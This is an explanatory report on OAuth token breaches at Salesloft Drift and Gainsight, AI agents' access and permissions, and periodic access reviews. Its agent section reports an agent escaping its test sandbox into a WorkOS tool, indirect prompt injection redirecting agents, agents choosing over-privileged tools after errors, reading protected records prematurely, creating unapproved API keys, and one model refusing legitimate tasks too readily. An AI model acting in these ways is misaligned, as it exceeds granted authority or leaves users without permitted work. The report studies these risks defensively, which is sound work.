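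On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Salesloft announced that it had found a security issue and asked administrators to reconnect. Krebs on Security (2025) notes that this first alert did not indicate that anyone had already stolen tokens. Salesloft later wrongly assured customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce that the incident did not affect them. Google reported on 28 August that the thief had also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts on 9 August. According to Krebs on Security, the thief also stole tokens for Slack, Microsoft Azure, OpenAI and many other services.

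Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally by changing its client keys. Customers who had connected Drift with API keys had to revoke the keys themselves in each service. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September.

Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, while Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". Neither has published a list. By September The Record's *Salesloft* was reporting "at least 700 victims", a stronger claim than Google's, which covered organisations that were only potentially affected. *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise*, a website that collects public statements, has 31 entries. They include Palo Alto Networks and CyberArk, both of which sell identity security, so companies with expertise in the subject were also affected.

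### Five days at Cloudflare

Cloudflare, whose large network protects and speeds up websites, used Drift to let visitors contact it. Cloudflare (2025) reconstructed what the thief did in its Salesforce account.

| Time (UTC) | What the thief did |
|---|---|
| 12 August, 22:14 | Logged in with the stolen credential and listed the types of record |
| 13 August, 19:33 | Studied how support cases are laid out and ran a first broad query |
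| 14 August, 00:17 to 11:09 | Counted accounts, contacts and users, and looked up the limits on requests |
| 16 August, 19:28 | Counted the support cases |
| 17 August, 11:11:56 | Started a bulk export of the support cases |
| 17 August, 11:15:18 | Finished the export |
| 17 August, 11:15:42 | Deleted the export job to hide it |

The export took 3 minutes and 22 seconds, so nobody could have been expected to stop it once it was running. But the thief had first logged in four and a half days earlier, and an alert on that login would have left plenty of time to respond. Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August, six days after the export, when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it. Among other customers, the restaurant software company Toast discovered its breach on 26 August and the web host Pantheon on 28 August.

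Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text, presumably because customers had pasted them into their support requests. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse. Those customers had never agreed to give Drift anything, and many had probably never heard of Salesloft.

### Gainsight and the tokens from 2017

Gainsight sells software that helps companies keep their existing customers, and it too connects to Salesforce through OAuth. On 19 November 2025, Salesforce told Gainsight about requests that used the Gainsight connector's tokens but did not come from Gainsight's servers, and it revoked those tokens. According to Krempges (2025), in *Salesforce Security Advisory FAQS (ARCHIVE)*, Salesforce first named three affected customers and extended the list two days later. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers hit by yet another third-party vendor breach* reports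 that Google knew of more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce accounts.

The next day somebody claiming to be the attacker emailed Mandiant a file of 285 tokens. According to Gainsight's *How We Accelerated a Year of Security Work in Weeks*, the investigation that followed found that the oldest token dated from October 2017 and the newest from August 2023. It also found that the attacker had tested about 250 of them on 22 October 2025 to see which still worked, then used the working ones to query customers' Salesforce accounts from 16 to 19 November. FINRA gives a longer period of unauthorised access, from 23 October to 19 November.

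Some customers had therefore approved a connection as long as eight years earlier, and according to Gainsight, the token issued then could still work. By late November, only about 66 of the 285 (23%) were still in Gainsight's systems, because customers had replaced the rest over the years.

The figure of 66 tokens is hard to reconcile with 200 potentially affected accounts. Some customers may have reconnected Gainsight without revoking the old token at Salesforce, which would let a thief keep using a token that Gainsight no longer held. Google's count may also include accounts where the thief tried a token and failed.

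The claim that the Drift breach led to the Gainsight incident came from the attackers. Many readers at the time believed it, and TechRadar's *Google security experts say Gainsight hacks may have left hundreds of companies affected* presented it as a discovery. TechCrunch's *Google says hackers stole data from 200 companies following Gainsight breach* quotes a ShinyHunters spokesperson as saying that Gainsight had been a Drift customer and was "therefore compromised entirely by us". Part of the claim is true, since Gainsight had said that the Drift breach affected it. Google also thought the Gainsight attack was probably the work of ShinyHunters or criminals associated with them. But in August Google had found no compelling evidence that ShinyHunters were behind the Drift thefts.

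The age of the tokens is evidence against a link to the Drift theft. Gainsight's systems could have contained the whole set only around August 2023, two years before anyone exported data through Drift. A thief who used something stolen through Drift to break into Gainsight in autumn 2025 should have found current tokens, but three quarters of the tokens in the set had been replaced by then. Gainsight's logs also cover that period, and Mandiant found no evidence in them that the tokens had come from Gainsight's systems.

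An old copy of the list could have been in a support record that the thief took through Drift. Gainsight searched its current systems and backups for the list and didn't find it, but the investigators never identified where the tokens came from. The link to Drift therefore rests on the attackers' claim, which journalists repeated, and the best available evidence makes it unlikely.

### Why misuse of a valid token looks normal

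In a 2026 account of the attacks that used the Drift, Gainsight and Klue connections, Microsoft writes that the activity "often appeared indistinguishable from legitimate integration behavior". Most alarms for stolen accounts respond to signs at login, such as repeated wrong passwords, an unfamiliar phone or a sign-in from an unusual country. A thief with a valid token sets off none of them, because Salesforce receives a request from an application that an administrator approved, for records that the application is allowed to read.

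The volume of data may not look odd either, because many connectors are built to copy records in bulk. If a thief used the token of Calder's connector to read the past five years of sales records, Neil would see the same application reading the same kind of record under his own name.

In the Drift and Gainsight cases, the attackers' requests could be told apart from genuine ones. Drift's genuine requests came only from a published set of network addresses, while the thief's came from rented servers and from Tor, a network that hides where traffic originates. Some of the thief's requests also carried the software name "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher". Salesforce noticed the Gainsight attack because the requests came from addresses that weren't on Gainsight's list. Many companies check only whether the login is valid and the application is approved, and those checks would have shown nothing unusual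 in either case.

To see more, a customer needs a record of each application's requests and someone who knows what is normal for that application. Microsoft's improved monitoring relies on Salesforce Shield: Event Monitoring, which records these requests, and on Microsoft's own security product, which it has a commercial interest in promoting. Mistakes are easy even with good records. Microsoft first published two network addresses as signs of the attack, then removed them after learning that they belonged to a researcher.

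### The chance of a loss among forty suppliers

A company rarely has just one connector. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Calder has given 40 suppliers standing access, and that each has a 1% chance in any year of losing its tokens to a thief. If the suppliers are independent of each other, the chance that all 40 keep their tokens safe is 0.99 multiplied by itself 40 times, or about 67%. The chance of at least one loss is therefore

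1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 33%.

The figure rises to 87% over five years. If Calder removed 15 of the connectors because it no longer used them, the yearly figure would fall to 22%.

This is the chance that a thief obtains at least one of Calder's tokens. The chance that a thief obtains a token and does serious harm with it is lower, because the thief might never use it, or it might give access only to the public tile catalogue.

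The suppliers aren't really independent, though, because they use the same few services, so a method that works against one often works against another. Salesloft and Klue both lost tokens after an intruder got into their code on GitHub. Suppliers are also each other's customers. When Drift's tokens leaked, Sophos had to ask three other suppliers whether their connections to Drift had exposed them. The Drift thief was also searching the stolen records for credentials to use in breaking into other systems.

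This kind of dependence changes the estimate. Suppose that in nine years out of ten each supplier has a 0.5% chance of losing its tokens, and that in the tenth year a criminal campaign raises this to 5.5%, so the average is still 1%. Because the losses bunch together, the chance of at least one in a year falls from 33% to about 25%, but the chance of three or more rises about fivefold, from 0.75% to 3.9%. Neil might then have to replace credentials at several suppliers at once, while those suppliers were dealing with hundreds of other worried customers.

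### What the customers controlled

There is a strong case that the suppliers failed, and that customers can hardly answer for a server they have never seen. An intruder was in Salesloft's GitHub account for months before anyone outside the company heard of it. Paddy Harrington, an analyst at Forrester, told CyberScoop in September 2025 that he didn't think the company was being fully transparent, and he criticised its security practices. Customers also couldn't have made the repairs themselves. Salesloft replaced secrets that had been left in its code, stopped allowing access by personal access token and cut privileges to the minimum needed.

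Cloudflare nevertheless accepted responsibility for its choice of tools. This was partly courtesy, but some customers of the same suppliers lost little or nothing, often because of how they had set up the connection.

The most effective restriction was not to connect Drift to Salesforce at all. Sophos (2025) used Drift without a direct connection, which greatly reduced the risk to its customers' data. At other companies, how much data was at risk depended on what the connection could reach. The search-software company Elastic had linked only one email account to Drift, and found that the thief might have read it. At Cloudflare, the thief could read support cases and count accounts, contacts and users, which looks like more access than a chat window requires. Cloudflare now advises companies not to give suppliers administrator accounts, which is the mistake Neil made.

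Okta, which sells identity products, had used both Drift and Gainsight. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), someone tried a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce account, but the attempt failed because Okta had configured Salesforce to accept requests only from approved network addresses. Since the token was valid, this is the clearest evidence in either case that a customer's own setting stopped the theft. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) adds that both suppliers had published their addresses before the attacks, so other customers could have set the same restriction.

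Limiting a token to approved network addresses takes work, and not every service offers the setting. Okta had to route its employees' traffic through a private network first, because it restricted people as well as programs. An address limit also gives no protection if the thief sends requests from the supplier's own servers. The Drift intruder had been inside Drift's cloud environment and might have been able to do this, at greater risk of discovery. Okta also recommends tying a token to a secret key held by the program that requested it, so that a copied token is useless by itself. This protection also fails if the thief can copy the key.

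Removing unused connectors is a simpler safeguard. Secureworks, a security company owned by Sophos, shut down Salesloft's Drift chatbot and all its connections in April 2025. The intruder was already in Salesloft's GitHub account by then but didn't begin exporting data until August. Microsoft now flags applications that have been idle for about 90 days, but that check would not have flagged Drift at Cloudflare, which used the chatbot daily.

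An expiry date would have helped much more against the Gainsight attack than against the Drift one. If every authorisation had ended after a year, no token in the file of 285 would have worked in 2025. The Drift thief took tokens from a live system and used them within months at most, so a one-year limit would have stopped only those that expired between the theft and their use.

After the attack, Gainsight changed its connector so that tokens rotate every few hours and each refresh token works only once. In January 2026, customers found that their Salesforce connections stopped after 30 days and needed new approval, regardless of use. Krempges (2025), in *Salesforce Security Advisory FAQs*, reports that Gainsight had not expected this and raised it with Salesforce. By 26 January the limit had been removed, on the grounds that the tokens already rotated automatically.

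Customers were probably relieved, having been without the connection for about three weeks during the investigation. Rotation also protects well against another theft of old tokens, because a token copied from a busy connector stops working the next time the connector renews. But rotation doesn't end the authorisation. If a customer stops using Gainsight and leaves the connection in place, the genuine program may never renew again, and a thief who has copied the last token can keep renewing it. The 30-day limit would have ended the thief's access.

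## What changes when the account holder is an AI agent

In the Drift and Gainsight breaches, attackers caused the harm with stolen tokens. The genuine connectors had done only what their programmers wrote. An AI agent can misuse its access without any theft, because a language model decides how to use that access while the agent is working.

Suppose Calder buys the agent that chases overdue orders. Each morning it looks for late orders, tries to find out why they are late, and writes to the customers. Neil connects it just as he set up the connector, from his administrator account with the "full" scope. Most of the faults in this arrangement, such as the excessive access and the missing end date, are old, but a few are new.

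### Unused permissions become options

The connector has permission to delete every customer in Salesforce, but its code contains no request to delete anything. That permission is dangerous only if a thief gets the token or the supplier changes the code. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, explains that developers largely fix an ordinary program's steps in advance, whereas an agent can choose its steps based on the task and whatever it has read. If Hannah tells the agent to "clear the overdue orders", it might write to sixty customers. It might instead close the orders, since that leaves none overdue and Neil's account allows it.

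An agent can act only through its tools, which are the functions its software lets the model call. If its only Salesforce tool reads delivery dates, the model can't delete customer records, even if the account's token allows it. But many agents have general tools that run commands or send any request the model writes, and an agent with these tools can use every permission on the account.

An agent can also find access that nobody meant it to have. In October 2026 an agent that a researcher was running through security exercises escaped its isolated test environment and got into an internal tool at WorkOS, which sells login software. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), the tool was open to the internet and accepted a predictable credential intended for developers' own machines. The agent first got in on 25 October and copied records in bulk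 on 30 October. It had no account at WorkOS, but it used the tool's existing access to the company's sales and customer support systems, so one weak credential exposed data from all of them. A human intruder could have done the same, but in this case no person had chosen WorkOS as a target.

### The confused deputy

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described an accident on a shared computer. A compiler, which turns code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could tell the compiler where to put their debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user did not have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

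Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, a program that has authority from one party and uses it on behalf of another who lacks it. The computer had checked the compiler's permission correctly, and nobody had stolen a password.

*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) calls company agents a modern case of the same problem, because an agent typically has much broader access than any one person who gives it a task. The problem can arise even when that person is honest. Hannah can't open Calder's supplier prices in Salesforce, but she can ask the agent why an order is losing money, and the agent can use Neil's permissions to open those prices.

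The request can also come from someone outside the company. Kim and colleagues describe indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into a document or web page that an agent will later read. This can work because a model receives both its user's instructions and the material it is working on as text, and may mistake the material for instructions. Calder's agent has to read customers' replies to do its job. If something in a reply led it to send that customer another firm's order history, the activity would look in Salesforce like an approved application reading records it was allowed to read. Replacing the agent's credentials afterwards would not help, because they never left its server.

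In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how often such redirection works when an agent has real permissions. They connected agents to 122 tools for managing cloud servers, databases, files and personal data, then combined 100 ordinary requests with 50 malicious ones. The attacks succeeded 84.8% of the time on average across four models. The rate was lower when the agent made a complete plan before starting (79%) than when it chose each step as it went (91%), presumably because a plan makes a sudden change of purpose easier to detect.

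These rates don't show how often attackers redirect agents in real companies. Zhang and colleagues wrote the attacks to be persuasive and tested the agents without added defences, and the models they tested, such as GPT-5, have since been replaced by newer ones. But the experiment does show why the breadth of an agent's permissions matters even if its credentials are perfectly safe, because a redirected agent can do only what those permissions allow.

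### Whether agents check before they act

An agent with broad access could in principle protect the company by checking whether each person is entitled to what they request. Zhao and Lin tested this with 100 pairs of tasks. The two versions in a pair contain the same request and differ only in a fact in the company's records. In one pair, a user asks the agent to pay an invoice to a new recipient. The recipient has passed verification in one version and failed it in the other. To pass the test, an agent has to complete the permitted version and do nothing forbidden in the other, so it can't succeed by refusing everything.

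The best of 11 model configurations, GPT 6.2 Astra, passed 59.8% of the pairs. Gemini 4 Neon passed 59.3% but made almost the opposite mistakes. Neon never took a forbidden action such as making a payment, but in 34% of the forbidden versions it opened protected records before checking whether it was allowed to. Astra did that in 6%, but it refused or delayed 32% of the legitimate requests.

In the forbidden versions, 78% of violations were premature reads, and 9% were wrong decisions by an agent that already had the relevant facts. An ordinary permission system would block the premature reads. If Calder's agent opens a supplier's bank details and then correctly declines to pay, the details remain in the text the model is working from and could appear in a later answer.

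Zhao and Lin kept some tasks partly because models found them difficult, so 59.8% is not an estimate of everyday reliability. Four models did better, passing 65% to 93% of a separate set of 24 tasks chosen before any testing. On the 12 of those tasks that restricted reading, the models' pass rates ranged from 31% to 86%, and a short checklist of what to confirm raised them all to at least 97%. The models could apply the rules once the checklist pointed them out, so a company that relies on checklists has to know in advance which checks each kind of request needs.

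Asking an agent what it would do is a poor substitute for watching it act. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) asked ten models whether to go ahead with a proposed action, then had them carry out the same tasks with tools. One task was to clean up generated files in a downloads folder, where a file can be recovered from the trash but not after permanent deletion. Every model stopped to ask the user less often when acting than when judging, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

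Pochampally's three human judges all agreed on only 79 of the 156 scenarios, so the right answer wasn't always obvious. The three models tested with explicit rules were at least 97% accurate. Pochampally also reports results from AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks based on real cases of agents exceeding their authority. The share of runs in which agents did so ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%, and prompt injection led to it less often than ordinary pressure did.

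### Choosing the more powerful tool

Agents may also use a more powerful tool than a task needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 544 scenarios. Each offers three standard tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can complete the task. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager. The standard tools go through the personnel system, with its checks and notifications, while one of the more powerful tools writes directly to the database. The standard tools sometimes return a temporary error, such as a lost connection.

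Six of the 11 models used a powerful tool before trying all the standard ones in more than 30% of scenarios. Errors from the standard tools had a large effect. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios, but turned to one after trying a single standard tool in 13 and after trying two in 35.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, repeated the test in October 2026 on eight models. With the errors on, two small models used powerful tools too early in 57% and 63% of scenarios. With the errors off, they used them in 8% and 6%. If Salesforce's ordinary interface were down for ten minutes, Calder's connector would fail and Neil would find an error in the log, but the agent might look for another way in.

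Parkinson and colleagues then tried two simple remedies together. They told the agent to prefer the least powerful tool that would work, and they labelled each tool with its level of power. For five of the models, the table shows the share of scenarios in which they used any powerful tool and the share they completed without one.

| Model | Used a powerful tool: no help | With both remedies | Completed without one: no help | With both remedies |
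|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 87% | 57% | 6% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77% | 39% | 19% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 63% | 51% | 4% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 2% | 51% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8% | 3% | 12% | 20% |

The remedies helped every model in the table, but three of the five still used a powerful tool in more than a third of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom used one, partly because it often gave up. It typically tried each standard tool once, received three errors and reported the failure, although a second attempt would have worked. This is safe but leaves the task for someone else to do.

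None of the 544 scenarios required the powerful tools, so an administrator could have prevented every one of these choices by removing those tools, without affecting the work. Real tasks are less clear-cut, and an agent may need a powerful tool once a month. But the result strengthens the case for removing permissions that an agent never needs, because instructions and labels only make the model less likely to use them.

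A third experiment found even higher failure rates, which should be interpreted more cautiously. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on "skills", which are written guides to a type of task. The models chose an unnecessarily broad skill, or in a few cases none, for 35.5% to 52.7% of requests. When given the right skill and asked to choose tools for it, they failed on 45.2% to 66.6%. But the scoring counts any tool outside the smallest sufficient set as excessive, even if it is harmless. The models also saw no labels and were not told to limit themselves.

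There may be no single minimum set of permissions for an agent's task. Suppose Calder's agent can tell a customer about a delay by email, which requires the customer's address and permission to send mail, or by posting on the order page, which requires permission to edit orders. Each method needs every permission in its set, and neither set contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) treats the choice between such sets as a security decision with no standard rule, and recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the access. Neil might prefer email because a mistaken email does less damage than a corrupted order, while someone worried about privacy could reasonably choose the order page.

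### Acting as the user or under its own name

Neil connected the agent through his own account, but he had other choices. The table compares three arrangements for an agent that works for Hannah.

| | Logs in as Hannah | Acts for Hannah under its own name | Has its own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can reach | Everything she can reach | The part of her access that she delegates | Whatever an administrator grants, which may be more than she has |
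| Whom the log names | Hannah | Hannah and the agent | The agent, and Hannah only if the software records who asked |
| Who is answerable | Hannah on paper, even for steps she knew nothing about | Hannah for the request, and the agent's owner for how it behaves | The agent's owner, if it has one |
| When she leaves | It loses access once Calder disables her account | It should lose the access she delegated | It carries on |

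The first arrangement is common and makes mistakes hard to investigate. South notes that services often log an agent's requests in a way that makes them indistinguishable from the user's own. If the log shows that Hannah Wirth deleted a customer record at ten past four on Friday, Calder can't tell whether it was Hannah, the agent, or a thief using her credentials. Timing would be a clue with the nightly connector, but it doesn't help here because the agent works whenever Hannah gives it something to do.

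Under the second arrangement, the access token identifies both the person who delegated the permission and the agent using it. The log can record both, and the agent can't give Hannah anything she isn't allowed to see. This prevents the non-malicious form of the confused deputy problem, in which an employee gets information through the agent that the system would refuse to give them directly. Text in a customer's email can still redirect the agent, but any damage is limited to what the permissions Hannah delegated allow.

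Giving an agent its own account suits work that doesn't belong to one person, such as the morning search for late orders, which Calder would probably want to continue after Hannah resigned. But the account then has the same weakness as any service account, since her departure no longer prompts anyone to look at it. A separate account also makes it easier for several people with different permissions to use one agent.

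Suppose the agent answers questions in the sales team's chat channel, and Hannah asks about a customer's discount. She is allowed to see the figure, but a trainee who reads the same channel is not. South notes that OAuth was designed for one user authorising one application, and that no widely used protocol covers an agent that serves a group. The safest rule would be to post only what every reader is allowed to see, but this would make the agent less useful to Hannah.

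### From a user to an agent to a sub-agent

Agents can divide a job among other agents, and each handover makes the original permission harder to trace. Suppose Hannah gives her agent permission to read orders and send email, then asks it to find out why sixty orders are late.

1. **Hannah to the agent.** She approves the access on a consent screen. The token names her and the agent, and Salesforce can check it.
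2. **The agent to a sub-agent.** The agent starts a second one to look up deliveries. This needs only order numbers and postcodes, but the simplest method is to give it the first agent's token. It can then send email too, and the log attributes its requests to the first agent.
3. **The sub-agent to the courier.** The courier runs an agent of its own to answer queries. It has no access to Calder's login system, so it can't easily confirm that the request goes back to Hannah.
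4. **A new permission.** The courier's agent asks for customers' phone numbers, which Hannah never agreed to share. By now she has gone home.

OAuth works well for the first step. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) conclude in *AI Identity* that it handles one handover but cannot check a chain of several. They argue that each handover should narrow the permissions, so that no sub-agent gets access that the person at the start didn't authorise. Extensions to OAuth can narrow a token in this way when one company's server issues all the tokens, but this is harder when the chain crosses into another company, as it does at the third step.

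The connector can work while Neil is asleep because he approved everything it would need in advance. Hannah's absence is a problem because nobody can list in advance everything an agent will need. South describes a way to send the question to the user's phone while the agent gets on with other work, which is reasonable for an occasional request. But if each of the sixty orders led to four questions and Hannah spent ten seconds on each question, she would be answering for 40 minutes. She would probably start pressing "Allow" without reading. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that this method can keep up with agents that work independently.

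Access is also harder to withdraw when it has passed along a chain of agents. If Hannah changes her mind on Saturday, Salesforce can refuse the first agent's next request for a token. But some newer tokens let the holder make a copy with narrower permissions and pass it on without contacting the server that issued the original. If the agents have used these tokens, the server may have no record of which copies exist, and South describes stopping them promptly as a largely unsolved problem.

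Many agents reach outside services through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol, which can add another handover that the user never sees. The protocol covers how the agent proves its identity to that server, but South notes that it doesn't fully standardise how the server logs in to Salesforce. If a developer gives the server one powerful credential for all its users, the server itself becomes a confused deputy.

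### Access that agents create

Suppose Hannah asks the agent for a list of late orders every Monday. It writes a small script, creates an API key so that the script can read orders, and schedules the script. Hannah gets her list but doesn't know that the key exists. Neil approved an application with administrator access, which included the power to create keys, but he never approved this key. He appears in the log as the key's creator because the agent acts through his account.

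The key now has a standing authorisation that nobody owns or has a reason to review. Retiring the agent wouldn't remove that authorisation, so Calder would face the same kind of clean-up as Microsoft did after the Midnight Blizzard attack, even though nobody had broken in.

Agents are also unreliable at deciding how much access to grant. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports results from AuthBench, a test of whether models can work out which permissions a task needs. Leading models omitted some necessary permissions and included unnecessary ones. An agent that added permissions after each failed run, as the developer of the payment-matching script did, could grant an administrator's role within a minute or two. The way models turned to more powerful tools after an error suggests that some agents would add permissions this way.

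New connectors can appear in much the same way. The Model Context Protocol has allowed an application to register itself with a server and receive an identifier automatically. South warns that this can produce large numbers of registered applications with no link to any developer or company. A registered application still needs someone's consent before it can get a user's data. But if Neil later finds an unfamiliar application in the list, he may have no way to find out who is behind it.

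There is little evidence on how often agents in real companies create lasting access, and most may never do it. That depends first on whether the agent has permission to create keys, accounts or other agents. Calder's order agent doesn't need that permission and got it only because Neil connected the agent from his own account.

### A service account or a new category

Existing methods can manage some of this, and there is a strong case for treating agents as service accounts rather than giving them a category of their own. An agent's access has the same six parts as any other grant, and it needs an owner and an end date for the same reasons. The breaches at Drift and Context.ai both involved AI products, but in each case a thief took ordinary OAuth tokens, and the theft didn't depend on a language model having used them. The faults that WorkOS found in its own tool were equally familiar.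 A company that builds a separate register for agents might also neglect older programs, whose keys can do just as much damage if stolen.

Otsuka and colleagues argue that agents need new identity systems, designed from first principles. They compare agents with people and find that agents have no body, no lasting memory by default and no legal standing, and that an agent can behave differently on different occasions when given the same input. Only the last difference clearly separates an agent from an ordinary service account. The others mostly apply to any non-human identity, such as a nightly backup script, which has no body or legal standing either. A credential can prove which program is making a request, which is a good guide to what a backup script will do next but a much weaker guide to what an agent will do.

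Commercial interests mainly favour a new category. Microsoft and Okta sell identity products for agents. WorkOS also sells products for agents, and it supported the work on South's paper. Even so, South warns that one agent could end up with dozens of identities if every vendor builds a separate system.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act doesn't define an agent, because it regulates AI systems regardless of how they are built. The paper advises providers to worry less about classification and to list everything the agent can do outside its own software, every system and dataset it touches, and everyone it affects.

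That advice fits Calder well. Neil could put the agent in the same list as the connector, with the same columns for owner, permissions and end date. He can describe what the connector does every night in one line, but for the agent he would have to list what its tools and permissions allow it to do, including whether it can create access for anything else.

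## Periodic access reviews and their limits

If Neil put the agent and the connector in one list, a named person would still have to go through it periodically and confirm or withdraw each program's existing permissions. This check is called an access review, or recertification. KuppingerCole, an analyst firm, classes it as a detective control, meaning it finds excess access after someone has granted it. Reviews typically happen on a schedule, such as twice a year, or after an event such as a reorganisation or a security incident. Few events prompt anyone to look at a program's access, so the schedule matters more for software.

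### Reviewing the connector, step by step

Suppose Calder reviews its software's access three years after Neil pressed "Allow".

1. **Inventory.** Neil exports every connected application, service account and key from Salesforce and the company's other systems. The connector's entry gives its scopes, the account it acts through (his own) and the date of its last use (that morning).
2. **Owner.** Calder makes the finance manager answerable for the connector, because her department uses the reports. Neil helps her with the technical questions but doesn't decide alone, since he would be judging his own work.
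3. **Evidence of use.** The logs show that the connector reads sales records at two each night and does nothing else. They can't show whether anyone needs the result, so the finance manager asks her staff and learns that two of them open the reports every morning.
4. **Decision.** She can keep the access, narrow it or remove it. She and Neil decide to narrow it.
5. **Removal.** Neil creates a Salesforce user that can read only sales records and reconnects the program through it. After one successful night, he revokes the old authorisation in Salesforce, because the old refresh token might otherwise still work. If the finance department no longer needed the connector, he could suspend its access for a few weeks before deleting it, so that he could quickly restore it after a mistake.
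6. **Record.** Neil writes down who decided what, on what evidence, and when the next review is due. Without this, an auditor couldn't tell a permission that somebody had checked from one that everybody had forgotten.

All these steps might take an hour of work over two days. In many reviews, a manager instead receives a long list and marks each line "keep" or "remove", which does the fourth step but skips most of the others.

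### What existing rules require

Some companies break a rule when they leave a program's account unreviewed, while others have no such rule to break.

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* is a catalogue of security measures that US government agencies use. Revision 5.1 requires an organisation to assign account managers and review its accounts, and it lists "service" as one type of account. Each organisation sets its own interval between reviews. The U.S. Department of Education's *Access Control Standards* (2025), for example, contains the department's own values for settings that the catalogue leaves open.

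A separate NIST control covers the permissions themselves. Organisations that adopt it must periodically check whether certain "roles or classes of users" still need their privileges, and remove any they don't need. This is closer to what the connector needs, but each organisation chooses the classes and could choose only groups of people. NIST also requires organisations to tell account managers when an account is no longer needed. It links account management to the procedures for staff resignations and transfers, but names no equivalent procedure for the end of a pilot project.

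PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard, is more explicit about software. Version 4.0.1, reproduced on the website WithPCI, requires companies to review all access by "application and system accounts". They must confirm that the access still suits the program's function, deal with any that doesn't, and have management acknowledge the result. BDO's *PCI DSS V4.0 Targeted Risk Analysis* lists this as a new requirement in version 4.0. It was a recommendation until 31 March 2025 and has been compulsory since.

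PCI DSS is stricter about people than about software. Companies must review user accounts at least every six months, according to myctrl.tools, a site that reproduces the standard's text. For software accounts, companies set the interval based on their own risk analysis. A separate requirement covers regular changes to programs' passwords, but a company could meet it without reviewing what those programs are allowed to do.

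A shop that hasn't reviewed the service accounts in its card-payment systems is breaking a rule. Calder keeps no card numbers in Salesforce and isn't a government agency, so neither standard requires it to review the connector. It could follow voluntary guidance such as the CIS Controls, which cover service accounts as well as staff accounts and warn about leftover test accounts.

OAuth connections create a further gap because these requirements refer to accounts and don't mention such connections. Before the review, the connector had no account of its own and acted through Neil's. Someone checking accounts would have found that Neil was a current administrator with good reason for his permissions, and might never have opened the list of applications connected to his account. A strict assessor might still have asked about them.

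### How accurate reviewers are

In *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (2024), Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues tested reviewers under nearly ideal conditions. They gave 102 people at a German university, mostly students of business computing and IT security, a one-page description of a fictional marketing department and a list of 160 permissions its staff held. Half the permissions were necessary and half were excessive, and the description contained enough information to tell them apart.

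The student reviewers took 22 minutes on average, or about eight seconds per permission. They removed roughly three quarters of the excessive permissions, along with about nine of the 80 necessary ones. Real reviewers have some advantages, since a manager knows her own staff, but they seldom have a page that settles every case, and their mistakes can stop someone's work.

Spending longer didn't generally make the students more accurate, but very fast reviews were poor. The six people who finished in six minutes or less left the department's permissions worse, on average, than they had found them, counting both the excess access they left in place and the access they wrongly removed. Two people gave the same answer 160 times. The students were fairly good at judging how well they had done, so a company could learn something about a review's quality by asking its reviewers.

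In real reviews, managers seem to remove much less access than specialists consider excessive. Baumer and colleagues asked ten experienced specialists how much access is excessive at medium-sized and large organisations, and their average estimate was 22.8%. Baumer and colleagues compare this with a case study in which managers removed only 1.2% of the permissions they reviewed, a figure taken from *Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling* (Groll, Kern and colleagues, 2021).

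Kern, who worked on both papers, describes the 2021 research differently in *Contributions to Data Quality in IAM* (2026). Reviewers at a large telecommunications company made 71,464 decisions and kept access in 93.9% of them, which implies they removed it in about 6%. The 1.2% and 6% figures are hard to reconcile, but both are far below the specialists' estimate of 22.8%. The company may have had less excess access than the specialists estimated, so error may not explain the whole gap.

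A second check can find excess access that an official review has just approved. Groll and colleagues used each reviewer's past decisions to predict what that person would have decided about other reviewers' cases. They then looked for permissions that a reviewer had kept but that the predictions suggested removing. In one part of the data, this produced 33 doubtful decisions, and the company's own specialists confirmed that 30 were mistakes. These figures don't give an overall error rate, because the method selects the most suspicious decisions.

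All these studies concern employees' access. Reviewers of software may well do worse, because they can't ask a program what it is working on.

### Why reviewers keep access that nobody needs

For *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014) interviewed people who carry out access reviews and identified five difficulties: the number of permissions, their technical complexity, the frequency of reviews, human error and exceptional cases. The specialists Baumer and colleagues interviewed ten years later confirmed the same five.

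An access review can only cover permissions that are on its list. In the Delinea survey that Help Net Security describes, 82% of organisations were confident that they could discover the non-human identities with access to their live systems. In another survey, 82% had found an AI agent or workflow that their security or IT staff hadn't known about. Although the surveys had different respondents, the results suggest that confidence is a poor guide to whether a list is complete.

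Reviewers also have trouble understanding the list. Jaferian and colleagues concluded that a reviewer needs to know about the user, the user's job, the access and how the access rules have changed. A typical entry for a program might be "svc-int-07, role: integration-admin", which gives a finance manager almost none of this information. She may not realise that the role can give permissions to other programs, the same power that made the test application at Microsoft dangerous.

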